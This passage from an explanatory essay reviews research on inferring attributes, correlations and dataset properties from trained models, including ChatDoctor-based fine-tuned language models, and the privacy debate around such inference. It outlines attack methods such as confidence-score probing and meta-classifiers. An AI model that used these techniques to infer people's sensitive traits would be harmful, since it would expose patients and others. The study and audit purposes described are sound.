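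In the preprint by Creţu and colleagues, the attacker generates 1,000 tables and divides the range of each known input into 100 equal intervals. A synthetic player counts as similar if each known input is within two intervals' width of the target's. If no player qualifies, the attacker widens the search by half an interval at a time until one does.

The researchers randomly selected four columns (three inputs and the price) 1,000 times, trained an LR model on each selection, and attacked 500 players' records per model. A guess counted as correct if it fell in the same third of X1's distribution as the true value.

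| How the attacker guesses X1 | Queries the model? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted correlations | Yes | 49.7% |
| Best earlier attacks | Yes | 46.5% |
| Correlation between X1 and the price only | No | 41.7% |
| Random draw from the marginal of X1 | No | 35.3% |

A random draw does slightly better than one in three, probably because many players share the same ratings and the thirds are not exactly equal. Knowing how X1 correlates with the price adds 6.4 percentage points without access to the model.

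The next 8 points come from the extracted correlations and the player's two other inputs, which the price-only attacker ignores. Those 8 points may overstate what the model contributes, because the known correlations already limit how X1 can relate to the other inputs. An attacker who kept all the synthetic tables, without filtering them by bin, might still learn something from those inputs, but the main comparison does not include such an attacker.

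The best earlier attacks query the model on the player's record, filling in the missing value with each candidate in turn to see how the model's confidence changes. The new attack beats them by 3.2 points, but it also uses the inputs' correlations with the price, which the earlier attacks do not need. It still puts half the players in the wrong third.

### Training records or population patterns

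Once the attacker has the correlations, they no longer need the model. The guess then depends only on the known part of the player's record, so two players with the same known values get the same guess even if only one of them was in the training data. Removing a player from the training data would also rarely change the guess, because one record in 2,000 has little effect on a correlation.

The attack should therefore work about equally well on similar players outside the training data. Creţu and colleagues define the target as a training record, and their main results include no comparison with such players. They could easily have made one, since nearly 14,000 Fifa19 players remained after they drew their training sample.

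Imputation is the standard statistical practice of filling in missing values from patterns in other records. An attacker who has a sample of similar people can impute a sensitive value without any model, so a correct guess does not show that the model leaked anything. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) examined this problem in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* On Texas hospital records, three earlier kinds of black-box attack identified patients' ethnicity correctly 58% to 64% of the time, while answering "not Hispanic" for everyone would have been right 72% of the time.

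They then measured a more realistic goal: picking out the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 candidates, about 28% of whom were Hispanic. The target model was a neural network trained on 50,000 records to predict surgical procedures, and the attacker had some real records from the same population.

| Attacker's real records | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With white-box access |
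|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The figures show the share of the 100 picks that were correct. The white-box attack uses the ten neurons whose activity correlates most with Hispanic ethnicity and combines their output with imputation. An attacker who has 5,000 records gains almost nothing from the model. White-box access doubles the success rate when the attacker has only 50, because the model supplies population patterns that the sample is too small to show. Black-box access helps much less, and most of its gains are within the margin of error.

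Jayaraman and Evans also tested whether being in the training data made a person easier to attack. They took the Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack flagged but imputation missed, 39 on average, removed them from the training data and retrained the model. The attack still flagged 23 of them, along with 11 others it had previously missed. Most of the exposure evidently did not depend on the patients' own records. It is less clear why the attack no longer flagged the other 16, since retraining alone can change which patients it flags. Checking this would have required retraining the model with their records left in.

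The direct comparison of members and non-members used models trained with differential privacy. The white-box attack was right for 49% of its picks among training records and 48% among other records. Differential privacy is designed to keep that gap small, so we can infer little from this result about ordinary models. It does show that a model can satisfy the guarantee and still help an attacker. With only 50 real records, white-box access to a differentially private model raised the success rate from 24% to 46%.

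Creţu and colleagues study an attacker who has no real records, so the model's patterns should matter most to this attacker. The imputation objection therefore changes what their result means but doesn't make it trivial. The extra accuracy is evidence that the model reveals patterns this attacker could not otherwise obtain, rather than evidence that it remembers individual footballers.

### Why some groups are more exposed

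Average accuracy can hide groups whose missing values are much easier to guess. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, trace much of the difference to how strongly the sensitive attribute correlates with the model's output within each group. They trained models on US census records to predict income and tried to infer marital status. When they strengthened the correlation between marital status and income among men and weakened it among women, the attacks became more accurate for men and less accurate for women, and the opposite change had the opposite effect.

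If most high earners in the training data are married, the model predicts a high income with more confidence when a query lists the person as married. An attacker can submit each record once as married and once as single, then compare the confidence scores. Kabir and colleagues used the pattern of these scores to rank 51 groups, defined by state, from most to least exposed. The attacker needed everyone's other attributes and income labels but nobody's marital status. For one of the attacks they tested, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.88. The researchers had deliberately given each state a different correlation, which may have made the ranking easier.

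They also attacked models trained on Adult, an older census table, without adjusting its correlations. One attack was right 70.0% of the time overall. On the tenth of the records that it selected as most exposed, using occupation, it was right 81.6% of the time. An attacker who imputed the values from data with the same distribution as the training data reached 81.5% on a similarly selected tenth. With data from a different distribution, imputation reached only 65.2%.

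Kabir and colleagues use this contrast to answer the imputation objection. They argue that outsiders rarely have data that match a private training set group by group, so imputation from imperfect data is the fairer baseline. When the attacker selected targets using four attributes instead of one, the attack beat even well-informed imputation, 86.7% to 77.9%. But the two methods may have selected different people, so this result does not show that the model revealed more than population patterns.

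These experiments rely on the correlation between an input and the output, a correlation that the attacker studied by Creţu and colleagues already knows. Correlation inference adds the correlations between the sensitive input and the other inputs. In both cases, a person is easier to attack when the data contain a strong pattern that applies to them, even if their own record didn't help create it.

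### Is a leaked pattern a privacy breach?

Many researchers who work on differential privacy would say that statistical inference is not a privacy violation. Ten of them argued this in a statement about the US census, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They were responding to a working paper that predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, and the working paper treated this as a weakness in the privacy protection.

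Bun and colleagues compare this to learning that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows this and hears that Mr S. smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. The medical studies did not violate his privacy, since they reached their conclusion before he was born. Similarly, predicting a voter's ethnicity relies on a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and the prediction can change if the voter moves across the country. They argue that if such inferences counted as violations, science would be an attack on privacy.

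The same reasoning applies to the attack on footballers and to guessing Bob's cholesterol from correlations in the insurer's table. That guess would be the same if Bob had never been a customer.

Creţu and colleagues nevertheless argue that leaking a correlation can violate privacy. A correlation can harm a whole group, as in their example of a depression model that links living in the inner city to drug use. That link is also unrelated to the model's purpose. The census statement concerns statistics that an agency chose to publish, whereas a clinic that releases a depression score has not chosen to publish anything about its patients' drug use. They also argue that extracted correlations let an attacker with no real records do what previously required a sample of them.

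Jayaraman and Evans take a position between these two. They see no additional privacy risk in releasing the model if the population patterns are already public, but they consider the concern legitimate if the patterns are not public and the model improves guesses about individuals. They add that people harmed by such a guess will not care whether it came from their own record or from everyone else's, and that they could not have prevented the guess by withholding their data.

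Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides make different comparisons. Differential privacy compares training with Bob's record and training without it, which is what Bob needs to know when he decides whether to contribute. Creţu and colleagues compare an attacker who can query the model with one who cannot, which is more useful to an organisation deciding whether to release it. A leaked correlation does Bob almost no harm by the first measure but can be a large leak by the second, so anyone who claims that a model "protects privacy" needs to specify which comparison they are using.

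### Confidentiality and language models

The owner of a dataset may want to keep its patterns secret even if releasing them would harm no one. The Musk table describes molecules, so its correlations cannot violate anyone's privacy, but a company that had paid for similar measurements might not want competitors to learn the correlations in them.

Researchers have begun to test language models for the same kind of leak. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) present it as a breach of confidentiality, distinct from a breach of individual privacy. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) on its patients' conversations might not want to reveal what share of those patients have HIV.

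The PropInfer benchmark uses ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' medical questions with doctors' answers. One task is to estimate the share of female patients. The researchers labelled 29,791 conversations by gender, of which 64% involved women, and used 15,000 for fine-tuning. The other tasks use 50,000 conversations and involve estimating the shares that concern mental disorders (5.1%), digestive disorders (12.7%) and childbirth (10.6%).

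In the simpler attack, the attacker gives the model an opening, such as a patient's greeting to a doctor, collects the text it generates, and counts how often the property appears. In the other, which adapts the meta-classifier method, the attacker fine-tunes many models on data with different shares of, say, women, and trains the meta-classifier on the frequency of certain words in their output instead of on confidence scores.

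Huang and colleagues fine-tuned some of the target models to produce only the doctor's answer to a given question, much as a classifier learns P(Y | X = x), and others to produce the whole conversation, including the patient's words. Counting properties in generated text worked well on the whole-conversation models, which is unsurprising, since they were trained to imitate patients. The word-frequency attack was particularly effective on the answer-only models when the property appeared mainly in the questions. A model can therefore reveal something about its inputs even when it is trained only to produce outputs, as Creţu and colleagues found with classifiers.

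The properties are different, however. The share of women is a one-way marginal, which Creţu and colleagues assume the attacker already knows. A correlation would show, for instance, whether women in the data ask about mental disorders more often than men do, which the overall shares of women and of mental disorders don't reveal. An attacker could try to find out by labelling each generated conversation for both properties, but PropInfer covers only single shares.

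The word-frequency attack also needs real conversations that differ from the training data only in the share being estimated. Someone with such a sample could estimate how gender relates to diagnosis without querying the model. The attack's success therefore does not show that a language model would leak correlations to an attacker who has no real data.

### What an audit can gain

An auditor can use correlation inference to check a developer's claim that its training data are representative. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 people, half of them older and half younger, and half have high incomes. Both proportions match the population. But 450 of the 500 older people in the training data have high incomes, compared with 300 of every 500 in the population. That leaves only 50 younger people with high incomes when there should be 200, so the model may perform badly for them.

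The correlation between age and income is 0.8 in the training data and 0.2 in the population. These values fall in different bins, so a successful attack would detect the difference. It would miss a difference between 0.4 and 0.9, since both values fall in the positive bin.

The auditor would also need a source for the marginals and the known correlations. If the developer provided them, a dishonest one could supply false figures. Even with correct figures, the attack on LR models with three inputs chose the wrong bin about 9% to 18% of the time on the three real tables. A suspicious result would be a good reason to demand access to the data but would not prove that the data were unrepresentative.

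A model trained with differential privacy can pass a membership inference test and still reveal correlations, so a privacy auditor checking for dataset-level leaks has to test for them separately.

European regulators have taken some notice of the research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to ensure that countries apply EU data protection law consistently. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when regulators may treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous, in which case the law would not apply to its operation. For a model to qualify, the chance of obtaining personal data about the people in the training set, whether from the model itself or through queries, must be insignificant.

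In paragraph 38, the EDPB notes that it may be possible to infer information from a model because its parameters represent relationships between the training data. Footnote 28 cites eleven works to support this, including the article by Creţu and colleagues. The tests listed in paragraph 55 cover attribute and membership inference, extraction and reconstruction of data, and similar attacks. The list includes neither correlation inference nor property inference, but the EDPB presents it only as a set of examples.

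The omission makes sense if the only concern is personal data, since a correlation across thousands of people does not identify any of them. But correlations can be used for attribute inference, which is on the list. In paragraph 37, the EDPB also accepts that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because they are statistical inferences. It does not say whether a guess about a person in the training data counts against anonymity when the same method would work equally well on someone outside it.
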